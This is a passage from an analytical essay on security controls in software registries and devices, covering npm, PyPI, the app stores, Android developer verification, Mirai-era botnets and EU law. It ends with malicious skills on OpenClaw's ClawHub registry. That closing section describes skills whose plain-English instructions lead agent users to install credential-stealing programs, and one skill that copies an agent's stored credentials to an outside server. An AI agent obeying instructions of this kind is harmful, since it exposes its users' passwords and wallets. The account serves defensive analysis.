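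Two changes to default settings probably matter more, because they protect users who take no action. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless the user had approved them. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) dates the release to 8 July, eight years after the eslint-scope script. GitHub had a reason to hesitate, since some popular packages legitimately use these scripts to build components on the user's machine. Also in July, GitHub's dependency update tool, Dependabot, began waiting three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

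Either default would have limited the Axios attack, which relied on an install script and lasted three hours. But attackers will adapt. They can put malicious code in the body of a package, where it runs when the victim's program starts, or program it to stay inactive for a week. The three-day wait also applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who requests the newest version from npm still gets it immediately. In October, GitHub (2026) released for testing a package firewall that can impose a waiting period on all of a company's downloads, including those by coding agents.

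### PyPI moved earlier with fewer resources

PyPI belongs to the nonprofit Python Software Foundation and relies heavily on volunteers. It nevertheless required two-factor login from all publishers by the start of 2024, whereas npm's 2022 rule covered only high-impact packages. On the eight-level scale of control, PyPI reached level 4, publisher verification, for its whole registry, while npm reached it only for those packages. PyPI also introduced trusted publishing well before npm did.

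In July 2026 PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old. This prevents someone with a stolen credential from adding a malicious file to an old version that users already trust. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed such an attack on PyPI. Nearly every other control in this history came after the abuse it was meant to stop.

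GitHub may have had reason to move slowly, because npm is larger than PyPI and each new rule breaks more people's release systems. Still, the comparison makes it hard to attribute npm's pace to a lack of money or staff. PyPI's stricter login rule did not end the attacks, since SC Media describes a year of high-profile attacks on both registries.

### The argument over review before publication

Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic vetting of code on npm in 2019. By April 2026 GitHub was scanning every version for malware, but only after publication, and a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. On 28 July, GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) that packages would have to pass the scan before anyone could install them. The scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it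 for manual review. This mandatory vetting is level 3 of the scale. By then npm had imposed the nominally stricter level 4 on its most important maintainers for four years.

The obvious reason it took so long is that developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm. Spending only ten minutes on each would take 5,000 hours of work a day, or 625 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. npm also succeeded because it was open, and developers came to expect that they could share a few lines of code or repair a broken release within seconds. An app store can check an app against the one platform it will run on, but a JavaScript package may run in a browser or on a server, and code that is harmless in one can be dangerous in the other.

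OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues for scanning packages before they are published. It reports that malicious packages used to stay available for six minutes to six weeks, and that all the damage happened during that time. Users can delay updates or filter downloads, but only the registry can stop a package from becoming installable. I see no good objection to this argument in principle, and GitHub has evidently come to accept it.

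The registry's administrators object that false alarms would do too much harm. GitHub pointed out in April that a scanner wrongly flagging 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day. Suppose 300 of a day's 30,000 packages are malicious and the scanner catches them all. It would also block 297 legitimate packages, about half of everything it stopped. GitHub had already had a milder version of this problem. It suspended its malware alerts in 2022 because they confused companies' private packages with public ones of the same name, and restored them only four years later, according to its *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026).

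The human confirmation that GitHub described in April and the five-minute decision it promised in July conflict less than OpenSourceMalware claims. npm can release the great majority of packages in five minutes, block the clearest cases automatically and hold doubtful ones for human review. But this only works if the scanner is rarely wrong about the packages it releases or blocks without review, and GitHub has published neither a false-alarm rate nor a catch rate.

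GitHub clearly expects some mistakes, since it asks developers to declare legitimate tools that look like malware, such as software for testing a company's defences, and explain their purpose. OpenSourceMalware objects that only honest developers will comply, and that they can never withdraw the declaration. The first objection is right, though the declaration still helps npm avoid blocking honest developers. The second is wrong, because npm's policy lets its staff approve a withdrawal.

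A more serious concern is that the scan may miss malware. Shai-Hulud spread while npm was, GitHub says, scanning everything, and scanning earlier helps only if the scanner recognises the malware. OpenSourceMalware expects the new scan to catch crude and familiar attacks, but not a package that turns malicious in an update weeks later or one that fetches its harmful part after installation. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (October 2026) reported on eight malicious packages with more than 40,000 downloads, but these are evidence against the new scan only if they were uploaded after it began.

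npm could have people review only the most influential packages, similar to what Mozilla now does with its most widely used extensions. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting the top 300 packages would halve the number of unvetted packages that an average package relies on, and that vetting 1,500 would cut it tenfold. Together, one new release from each of the top 400 packages would contain over 100,000 changed lines. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take about 250 hours, which a company of GitHub's size could staff. The volume of code is therefore a strong reason not to review every package, but a rather weak reason not to review the most influential ones.

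Even so, a list of 400 would probably have included eslint-scope and missed event-stream, which had more than a thousand packages ahead of it.

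## Mobile app stores: review from the start and review added later

npm's sheer volume made human review of every package look impractical. Apple, with far fewer submissions, had people look at every one from the day its App Store opened in July 2008. Google opened Android Market, which it later renamed Google Play, three months afterwards and let developers publish without approval. The two stores offered similar products to similar customers, so they come closer to a natural experiment than anything else in this history. The comparison is still a loose one, because the phones differed as well as the stores.

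### Apple: a person looked at every app

Before the App Store launched, Apple told developers that it had to approve every application, according to Cult of Mac. Apple announced in *iPhone 3G on Sale Tomorrow* (2008) that more than 500 apps would be available at launch. Ordinary iPhone owners couldn't install apps from anywhere else, because the phone ran only software that Apple had signed. On the eight-level scale of control, Apple began with human review (level 5) and a host that refuses unapproved code (level 6). Firefox, by contrast, took years to stop add-ons from bypassing its catalogue.

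Apple's early app reviews were brief. In 2009 the US Federal Communications Commission asked Apple how it approved apps, and Fortune's *40 staffers 2 reviews 8500 iphone apps per week* (2009) summarised the reply. Apple received 8,500 new apps and updates a week and had 40 full-time reviewers, at least two of whom studied each submission. Each reviewer therefore had to complete at least 425 reviews a week, out of a total of at least 17,000, which left less than six minutes per review in a 40-hour week. Apple received only about 1,200 submissions a day, and npm now receives roughly 25 times as many.

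Besides security problems, reviewers looked for bugs, crashes, material unsuitable for children and apps that made the phone less pleasant to use, according to Apple's reply, quoted in Edible Apple's *Apple's response to the FCC sheds light on its app review process* (2009). A reviewer can notice in six minutes that an app crashes or imitates a bank, but can rarely find a function that the developer has deliberately hidden.

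In September 2015 the App Store had its best-known failure, XcodeGhost, in which developers unknowingly submitted infected apps. Developers use Xcode to turn their source code into a finished iPhone app. The genuine version was slow to download in China, so some developers there downloaded tampered copies from file-sharing sites. The altered Xcode added malicious code to every app it built, and that code sent details of the phone and the app to an outside server. Apple approved the infected apps, including a version of WeChat, China's dominant messaging service. XcodeGhost affected about 2,500 apps and 128 million users, according to Apple emails that emerged in a 2021 court case.

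Neither an identity check nor a source code review would have caught the attack, because the developers were who they said they were and the malicious code entered only when Xcode built the app. Reviewers had to find it in the finished app. Once researchers had exposed the attack, Apple's control of the only store did help, because removing an infected app there stopped ordinary users from downloading it.

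### Android Market: publish first, remove later

Google opened its store to users on 22 October 2008 and to developers' uploads five days later. Developers paid a one-time fee of $25, which Google said would ensure that each was "authenticated and responsible". Google explained in *Android Market* (2008) that their apps could then reach users "without further validation or approval". The fee probably discouraged some throwaway accounts, but paying it was weak proof of identity.

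Google relied largely on users to rate apps and report problems. On the evening of 1 March 2011, it learned that its app store was distributing a family of malicious apps later known as DroidDream. Some were doctored copies of other developers' apps. Google counted 58 malicious apps and about 260,000 affected devices, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Takes Heat Over App Security*.

Android's sandbox normally keeps each app away from other apps' data, but DroidDream got around it by exploiting flaws in Android. Google had already fixed those flaws in Android 2.2.2, but many phones still ran older versions, and their owners often had to wait for a manufacturer or mobile carrier to supply the update. Cannings (2011) wrote in *An Update on Android Market Security* that Google removed the malicious apps from the store within minutes of learning about them. It then deleted them remotely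 from users' phones and sent those phones a program that undid the damage. Google believed that the attackers had obtained only codes identifying the phones, but conceded that they could have taken more.

Commenters on the announcement disagreed about how fast Google had responded. One wrote that the developer of a copied app had spent almost a week trying to reach somebody at Google. Another replied that the early complaints were about piracy and that Google had acted as soon as it received a security report. If both were right, Google received the first warning days earlier but treated it as a copyright matter.

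The same readers were already having today's argument about identity checks. Some wanted Google to inspect apps as Apple did. Others were more alarmed that Google could delete software from their phones, and one feared that governments would use that power against opposition movements. Another suggestion was that Google verify every developer's address, telephone number and credit card, and hold back apps from unknown developers for a week. Google did not introduce identity verification on Play until 2023.

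### Bouncer, human review and Play Protect

Eleven months after DroidDream, Google revealed an automated scanner codenamed Bouncer. According to Lockheimer's *Android and Security* (2012), Bouncer compared each new app with known malware and previously analysed apps, and ran it on a simulated phone to look for hidden behaviour. Google ran the same tests on apps already in the store and checked new developer accounts for signs of repeat offenders. It presented the lack of an approval process as an advantage. Bouncer therefore belongs at level 2 of the scale, or at level 3 if the scan had to finish before anyone could install the app, which Lockheimer did not specify.

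Running an app can reveal malicious behaviour that a search for known malware misses, but only if that behaviour occurs during the test. An author who knows how to detect the simulated phone can program the app to hold off its malicious behaviour until it runs on a real one. Hulk had the same problem with Chrome extensions.

Lockheimer credited Google's efforts with a 40% fall in potentially malicious downloads between the first and second halves of 2011. The first half included DroidDream, so some fall was likely even without a better scanner. But Android was growing very quickly, and if total downloads rose over the year, the malicious share fell by more than 40%. Google said the store had passed 11 billion total downloads, but it didn't break that total down by half-year or say how many downloads were malicious, so outsiders can't tell how large either effect was.

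In March 2015 Google disclosed that it had started reviewing apps before publication "several months ago". In *Creating Better User Experiences on Google Play*, Kim (2015) described a team of experts who looked for breaches of store policy. Developers had noticed no change, and Google still expected to approve apps within hours. Kim did not say that a person looked at every app, and the speed suggests that software decided many cases. Google had taken about six years to move from the open publishing of 2008 to review before publication.

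Store review does not cover apps that Android users install from a website, a message or another store. Installing an app directly, without a store, is known as sideloading. Google responded by scanning apps on the phone itself, and in 2017 it brought this scanning together under the name Play Protect. Play Protect checks apps from any source and can warn the user, block an installation or disable an app that Google later finds harmful. Improving Play Protect can therefore reduce harm without any change to the store's review.

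Google Play already had some human review when it added publisher verification, level 4 of the scale, in 2023. According to Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* (2025), from 31 August that year the store required a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit identifier that the data company Dun & Bradstreet issues to businesses.

### What Google's own figures can show

Google's most useful safety figures are installation rates, because they measure what reached users. In its Android security review for 2018, Google found a potentially harmful app on 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Play. The rate was about eight times as high, roughly 0.64%, on devices that also used other sources.

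The gap is large enough to take seriously, but we can't attribute all of it to Play's review. People who install apps from elsewhere may be looking for pirated games or live where Play is unavailable, and they might run greater risks with any store. The count also depends on Google's definition of harm. The harmful share of downloads from Play doubled in 2018, largely because Google had begun to count click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on advertisements. When the definition stays constant, Google's figures are reasonable evidence of a trend in known malware, but they can't show how much malware its scanners miss.

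More recent announcements tend to give totals. Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of Play and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. Play Protect identified 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store that year. These totals can rise just because detection improves, and they don't measure how many people installed the apps that got through.

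Google also says that a Play Protect feature covering 2.8 billion devices blocked 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025, or about one for every eleven devices. The feature blocks apps that come from browsers or messages and request sensitive permissions, so some of the blocked apps were presumably harmless. Android Authority nevertheless treated each block as a dangerous app avoided.

Outside researchers have found some of the malware that Google missed. Droid Tools' *Over 42 million downloads* reported that the security company Zscaler had found hundreds of malicious apps on Play, with more than 40 million downloads between June 2024 and May 2025. The store had scanning, human review and identity checks throughout that period. Without the total number of downloads from Play, we can't calculate what share were malicious, and one person may have downloaded several of the apps. But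 malware still reached many phones under the strictest controls Google had yet applied. In March 2026, Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* argued that Google should worry more about malware in its own store than about sideloading.

### Identity checks beyond the store

Google had already decided to extend identity checks to apps distributed outside Play. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) announced in August 2025 that certified devices, the phones and tablets that Google approves to carry its apps, would accept only apps from verified developers. Frey's main evidence was that Google had found more than 50 times as much malware from sideloaded sources as on Play. Frey did not specify whether this was a count of apps, installations or something else.

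To comply, a developer first proves their identity to Google, then registers each app's package name, the unique identifier Android uses to recognise it, and shows that they hold the key used to sign the app. When a user tries to install the app, a service on the phone checks the registration. Google confirms who the developer is without inspecting the app, which Frey compared to an airport identity check that is separate from the bag search. The system is meant to make it harder for someone whose malware Google has removed to return the next day under another name.

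The first phase that Frey announced covered every app that users in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand installed starting in September 2026, whatever its source. In June, Google (2026) limited this phase to apps from seven stores, run by Google, Honor, Oppo, Samsung, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi. The rule took effect on 30 September. Apps that users sideloaded or got from other stores remained exempt until 2027, although sideloaded malware had been Google's main reason for the rule.

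The change was therefore small at first. Most Play developers had already verified their identities, and by June Google had registrations for over 99% of their apps. In November Google announced that the global rollout would begin in January 2027 with the same seven distributors. It will spread to all installation sources over several months, according to the statement quoted in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). Google said registered apps already made up over 99% of all Android installs. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the remainder still matters to the developers of those apps. The figure weights apps by how often people install them, so the other 1% could still include many little-used apps.

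### Exceptions for hobbyists and power users

Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without paying the $25 fee or showing a government document. Pogorelec reports that Google raised the number of devices these accounts can share an app with from 20 to 50. Companies can install unregistered apps on devices they manage. Programmers can still use adb, a developer tool that installs apps from a computer.

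Everyone else can use what Google calls the advanced flow, which Forsythe introduced in *Android developer verification* (2026) after experienced users asked to take their own risks. The user turns on a developer setting, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. After authenticating again, they can allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely, though each such app still triggers a warning.

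Google designed these steps to counter scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing a fake banking or security app. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote session, and the one-day wait gives the victim time to ask somebody else. Google had reason to be cautious because malicious software had exploited Chrome's developer-channel exemption. The delay should make the Android exemption much harder to abuse, though it won't stop a patient scammer who has already won the victim's trust.

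According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, if a user switches off the advanced flow, Android will refuse updates to unregistered apps unless the user installs them through adb. Someone who turns it off to be safer may therefore stop receiving security fixes for those apps.

### The dispute over openness

F-Droid, a non-profit catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, has been the most prominent opponent of Google's new registration rule. Its board member Marc Prud'hommeaux warned that registration would create a "choke point", as Ticong reported in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (2025). F-Droid reviews apps to exclude advertisements and trackers, and needs to know little about their authors. Google's rule requires developers to be identified but doesn't involve checking their software. A careful project could therefore lose its normal route to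 users even though its apps were safe, and a verified developer could distribute a bad app until somebody caught it.

According to Neowin's *Google's shocking developer decree struggles to justify the urgent threat to F-Droid*, F-Droid says it can't force thousands of volunteer developers to register. It says it also can't register their apps itself, because it would then be taking over the developers' package names and the exclusive right to distribute apps under them. In a statement quoted by OSnews, F-Droid predicted that the rule would end the project in its present form and leave its users unable even to update their apps.

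Google answered in *Let's talk security* that sideloading was "not going away" and that verified developers could distribute their apps wherever they liked. It has since allowed a package to have several registered signing keys, let developers ask for a review when someone else already uses a name, and published a guide for apps in open-source catalogues. These concessions should help developers who are willing to register, but they do nothing for an app whose author has lost interest or refuses on principle.

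The campaign site Keep Android Open says the rule irrevocably blocks people's right to run the software they choose. That was a fair description of the original plan, which gave ordinary users no practical way to install unverified apps, but it is too strong now that they can use the advanced flow. F-Droid still objected after the change, and in July 2026 called the system a virus disguised as a harmless process, as the Chinese news portal Sina reported in *F-Droid抨击谷歌开发者验证机制* (2026).

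The objection about Google's power is harder to answer. Developers who want to reach the public must now normally depend on Google's registration system, even if they never use its store. Google can't legally verify people in some sanctioned countries, so developers there can't offer a registered app to users elsewhere. Developers with good reason to remain anonymous can use the limited account or rely on the advanced flow, but neither is much use for reaching thousands of ordinary phones.

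Google's case for verifying developers' identities is strongest for repeat offenders, since a new identity is harder for a criminal to get than a new account. It is weaker for criminals who can buy or borrow someone else's identity, and verification would not have stopped the attackers who took over Cyberhaven's legitimate Chrome extension. Google says it saw the benefit first hand after introducing checks on Play in 2023. Its case would be much more convincing if it published the rates of harmful apps before and after that change, particularly for developers it had already banned.

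## Connected devices: security required by law after botnets

Apple and Google could set rules for app developers because each ran the store where most of its phone users got their apps. No company had similar control over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Dozens of manufacturers made them, ordinary shops sold them, and no company could keep badly made ones off the internet. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of these devices and used them to knock websites offline. Legislators later took on part of the gatekeeper's role, which is level 7 on the eight-level scale of control.

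### Devices without a gatekeeper

Mirai exploited devices that accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet, often with a username and password that the manufacturer had given every unit of the model. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) traced passwords in Mirai's code to products from dozens of manufacturers, including a Panasonic printer with the password 00000000 and a Dahua camera with 666666. Most such devices had no screen that could warn their owners, and many manufacturers had no good way to send them security fixes.

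Mirai mostly harmed people other than the owners of the infected devices. Its operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines together send a victim more traffic than it can handle. An infected camera can keep filming during such an attack, so its owner may never notice. On the day of Mirai's first famous attack, 41.5% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, but about half of the victims that Antonakakis and colleagues later identified were in the United States. Buyers had little reason to pay extra for a camera that couldn't be used to attack websites in another country, and a manufacturer that spent money on security risked losing sales to one that didn't. Google, by contrast, had acted against silently installed Chrome extensions after its own users complained.

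Retailers did not keep insecure devices off the market. Best Buy and Walmart listed the Superbox, a television streaming box, for around $400, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025). The box was advertised as offering more than 2,200 paid channels and streaming services with no subscription. Security experts warned that it required software that relayed strangers' internet traffic through the buyer's home connection, and that criminals often used such relays for advertising fraud and account theft. The company behind the box responded that it could not control what software its customers used.

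### How researchers counted Mirai

Each device infected with Mirai tried random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. If exactly one pair on the list worked for that device, a single visit had about a 16% chance of finding it (10 in 62), but repeated visits made up for the low odds. After a successful login, the infected device sent the new device's address and password to a server, and a separate program then logged in and installed the malware. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could soon be infected again.

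A botnet is a network of infected machines under one operator's control, and its size is hard to measure from outside. Antonakakis and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that records any traffic it receives. The Mirai botnet probed addresses almost at random from about 4.3 billion possible ones, so roughly one probe in 900 reached the telescope.

The researchers could tell Mirai's probes from other traffic by their sequence numbers. Software normally picks this number at random, but Mirai set it to the address it was probing. Over seven months, the researchers expected about 86 packets to match by chance and recorded 116.2 billion that did match.

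These probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but internet providers regularly give home devices new addresses, so one camera could be counted many times. The researchers therefore counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. By that measure, Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices, roughly a ninetieth of the number of addresses.

Mirai started on 1 August 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes in the early phase. In September it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at the end of November, after a new variant began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers.

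Security cameras, video recorders and home routers made up most of the devices that the researchers could identify. They identified devices from the text that each one returns when someone connects to it, but only 31.5% of those responses revealed the type or manufacturer. The ranking of device types is therefore less certain than the size of the botnet.

Together, these weak machines did a lot of damage. On 21 September 2016, Mirai sent 623 gigabits of traffic per second at Krebs's website, 35 times the average of the earlier attacks on it. A month later, attacks on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. By then, Mirai's author had published the source code, and competing criminals were building their own versions.

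### Faster repairs than the law could offer

By the end of February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices, a sixth of its peak. Internet providers were probably responsible for much of the decline. Since September, infections had fallen by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90.2% on that of the Vietnamese provider VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues took these drops as a sign that some providers had intervened. Deutsche Telekom, which could update its customers' routers automatically, repaired them soon after the November attack.

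Blocking Mirai's traffic at the internet provider does not change the password on a customer's camera, so the number of infected devices can fall much faster than the number of vulnerable ones. Lasting improvement required manufacturers to sell more secure devices. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended unique passwords, network access closed by default, automatic updates and perhaps certification.

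### From voluntary codes to the Cyber Resilience Act

Governments at first mostly gave advice. The UK published a code of practice for manufacturers, and the European standards body ETSI turned similar advice into a technical standard, EN 303 645. Legal duties followed in California, under its law SB-327, and in the UK. Both laws targeted shared factory passwords. The EU also added security requirements to its rules for radio equipment. All of these measures came before the first duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers a much wider range of products, including software.

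The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre. Its duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, almost ten years after Mirai's attack on Krebs. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers have three years from the Act's entry into force to prepare for its main requirements, about twice as long as Mozilla took between announcing extension signing and enforcing it.

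The reporting duty gives manufacturers 24 hours to notify the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* that the report goes through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In *Get Ready* (2026), Skadden says that companies previously shared such information mostly by choice, and it expects the new duty to put more pressure on them to repair the flaws.

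The Act does much less about devices people already own. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exception is the reporting duty, which covers products of any age, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. The duty to deal with vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period, so a manufacturer may have to tell the authorities that criminals are breaking into an old camera but not have to fix the flaw.

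NCSC Ireland says responsibility for vulnerabilities lasts for a product's full operational life. Addleshaw Goddard gives a narrower account, which relies on guidance the European Commission published in July 2026 and is probably safer to follow. The difference matters because a working camera can easily outlast its manufacturer's support. Manufacturers have to report only the flaws they know about and do not have to search their old products for others, so a careless company may have less to report than a careful one.

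According to TechTarget, the reporting duty also applies to open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source software without selling it as a manufacturer would. This gives the authorities a source of reports when attackers exploit a widely used component, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking every contribution before release.

### The American label

The United States tried a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for consumer wireless devices. A label could help buyers who care about security but can't judge it. It helps potential victims of DDoS attacks much less, because they don't control which devices other people buy.

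There has been little chance to test whether the label works. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up its framework in March 2024. It conditionally approved 11 organisations to administer the label and made UL Solutions, a testing company, the lead (FCC, 2026). In June 2025 the agency paused the programme over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. UL stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026).

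On 13 April 2026, 25 months after the framework, the FCC chose a replacement, ioXt Alliance, and said that it looked forward to finalising the programme's implementation with the new lead. This is a poor record for the programme, but it is not much of a test of labelling, because we can't see whether shoppers would have paid more for labelled devices. The delay does show that, without a legal deadline, a dispute over a single administrator could hold up the whole scheme while manufacturers kept selling unlabelled devices.

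### The same devices, ten years later

Mirai's successors became much larger. Aisuru appeared in 2024 and had spread to at least 700,000 routers, cameras and similar devices by October 2025, according to Krebs (2025). Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated that it had infected one to four million devices. The wide range suggests that infected devices are still hard to count.

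Aisuru's operators also rented out infected devices as residential proxies, which send a customer's traffic through a stranger's home connection so that it looks like ordinary household activity. Krebs reported that some of the demand came from companies collecting web pages for AI projects. Criminals could now earn a steady income from a hijacked camera without using it to attack anybody, which gave them a reason to keep it running unnoticed.

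In October 2025, Aisuru's operators used the botnet to launch Kimwolf, a variant that could infect devices behind a home router's protection (Krebs, 2026). Mirai had mostly infected devices that anyone on the internet could reach. One of the main recommendations after Mirai was to close that access by default, but this was no longer enough to protect a badly secured device.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices, and some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the peak of Mirai's attack on Krebs. Most of the infected devices were video recorders, web cameras and routers, much the same types that Mirai had mainly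 infected.

The operation's effect is unclear. Cloudflare (2026) reports that its network, which protects websites from such attacks, blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second, the quarter after the operation, and 251 in the third. The company suggested that the fall might reflect the March operation, but the effect would then have taken more than three months to appear, and the third-quarter figure was still almost twice the first-quarter one. In August alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

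### Devices that arrive infected

Shops still sell new devices that come with malware, so the problem is not limited to old cameras and routers. The BadBox 2.0 botnet compromised more than ten million devices, and Google said that criminals had installed the malware in advance. The devices ran the open-source version of Android without Google's certification or security protections. Google sued the operators in July 2025. *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators* (Schneier, 2025) described the lawsuit as a private company "stepping into a regulatory void left by governments".

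A rebuilt version of the botnet used the same class of cheap devices to send about 40 billion fraudulent advertising requests a day at its peak, according to findings by the security company HUMAN reported in ThreatRoundup (2026). It also rented out the device owners' internet connections (Zorz, 2026). HUMAN disrupted the network in November 2026 but expected its operators to adapt, as they had after the previous year's takedown.

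Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes another case, a backdoor in more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes. Google concluded with high confidence that their manufacturer, Videostrong, had built it deliberately and sold access to criminals. A law that requires manufacturers to report attacks on their products will do little against a company like this. Regulators would have to find the devices on their own and keep them out of shops, and many sellers may be in other countries.

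### How slowly insecure devices disappear

Suppose one million insecure cameras are in use when a strict law takes effect, no more are sold, and owners retire 15% of the remaining cameras each year. After five years, 1,000,000 × 0.85⁵, or about 444,000, would still be in use, even though the law had stopped all new sales of insecure cameras.

The 15% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

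| Share retired each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% |

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin in December 2027. If 15% of insecure devices go out of use each year, 44% of those in use on that date would still be running in December 2032. Attackers also don't need all of them to build a large botnet. At the same rate, ten million insecure devices, about the number in BadBox 2.0, would take more than 17 years to shrink to the 600,000 that Mirai controlled at its peak.

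Continuing sales make the outlook worse. If sellers that ignore the law add 50,000 insecure cameras at the end of each year, about 629,000 are in use after five years, 444,000 from the original million and 185,000 newer ones. The year-end total never falls below 333,000, because at that level the 15% that owners retire each year equals the 50,000 that sellers add. Stopping those sales would then matter more than persuading compliant manufacturers to improve further.

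The calculation assumes that insecure cameras can never be fixed, which is too pessimistic where manufacturers can send updates. Deutsche Telekom fixed its routers without waiting for customers to buy new ones. Google deleted DroidDream from phones remotely and eventually switched off old Chrome extensions. The slow decline applies to devices that nobody can update or whose owners never update them, and could also apply to agents that people install on their own machines and then neglect.

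## ClawHub, the skill registry of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's developers run ClawHub, the registry where most OpenClaw users find skills, so they can change its rules for everyone at once. No single company could set security rules for all the cameras that Mirai infected. ClawHub began scanning skills eleven days after the first known malicious uploads, but it took at least four months, and perhaps nearly ten, to make new skills wait for the scan result.

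### A viral agent and its first malware

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw under the name Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after a trademark request, and soon renamed it again. In January 2026 it passed 100,000 stars on GitHub. By March it had more than 250,000 and had overtaken React, a popular JavaScript library, as the most-starred software project, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*. Many of the new users were not programmers. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday in March, while the company's engineers installed OpenClaw for students, retirees and office workers. People who needed help installing OpenClaw were unlikely to spot a dangerous command in a skill.

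Attackers were uploading malicious skills by late January. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* counts at least 14 between 27 and 29 January, while Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) counts 28. By 1 February a second wave had brought the total to more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub.

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) gave the first full count of malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then in the registry, and he checked every finding himself. He classified 341 skills, about 12% of the total, as malicious. Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

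VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February, traces 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account. VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, describes two malware files that also appear in Koi's report, so this account was probably behind most of ClawHavoc. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have stopped much of the campaign, or at least forced the attackers to open many more accounts.

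The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders and automatic updaters, and 29 of them used variants of ClawHub's own name. Their instructions required users to first install another program, which stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attackers mainly targeted people who kept OpenClaw running continuously, often on a dedicated Mac mini.

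The skills themselves contained almost no code. When VirusTotal examined one that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus program flagged it, because the harmful part was an instruction in plain English. Two subtler skills outside the campaign appeared to work as advertised but hid a backdoor, and another posed as a weather tool while it copied the agent's stored credentials to an outside server. Neither Koi nor VirusTotal estimated how many people the malware had reached.

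### The scan of 7 February

Steinberger first responded on 2 or 3 February by adding a feature for reporting bad skills, according to Secure Blink. Meanwhile, VirusTotal had offered to build its analysis into ClawHub's publishing process. OpenClaw announced that this integration was complete on 7 February, five days after the offer, according to OneClickClaw's *Managed AI Hosting Just Got a Security Upgrade* (2026).

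OpenClaw described the steps in its announcement. When an author published a skill, ClawHub packed the files into an archive in a fixed way, so the same release always produced the same archive. It then computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes, and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had already analysed that archive, ClawHub used the existing result. Otherwise it uploaded the whole archive.

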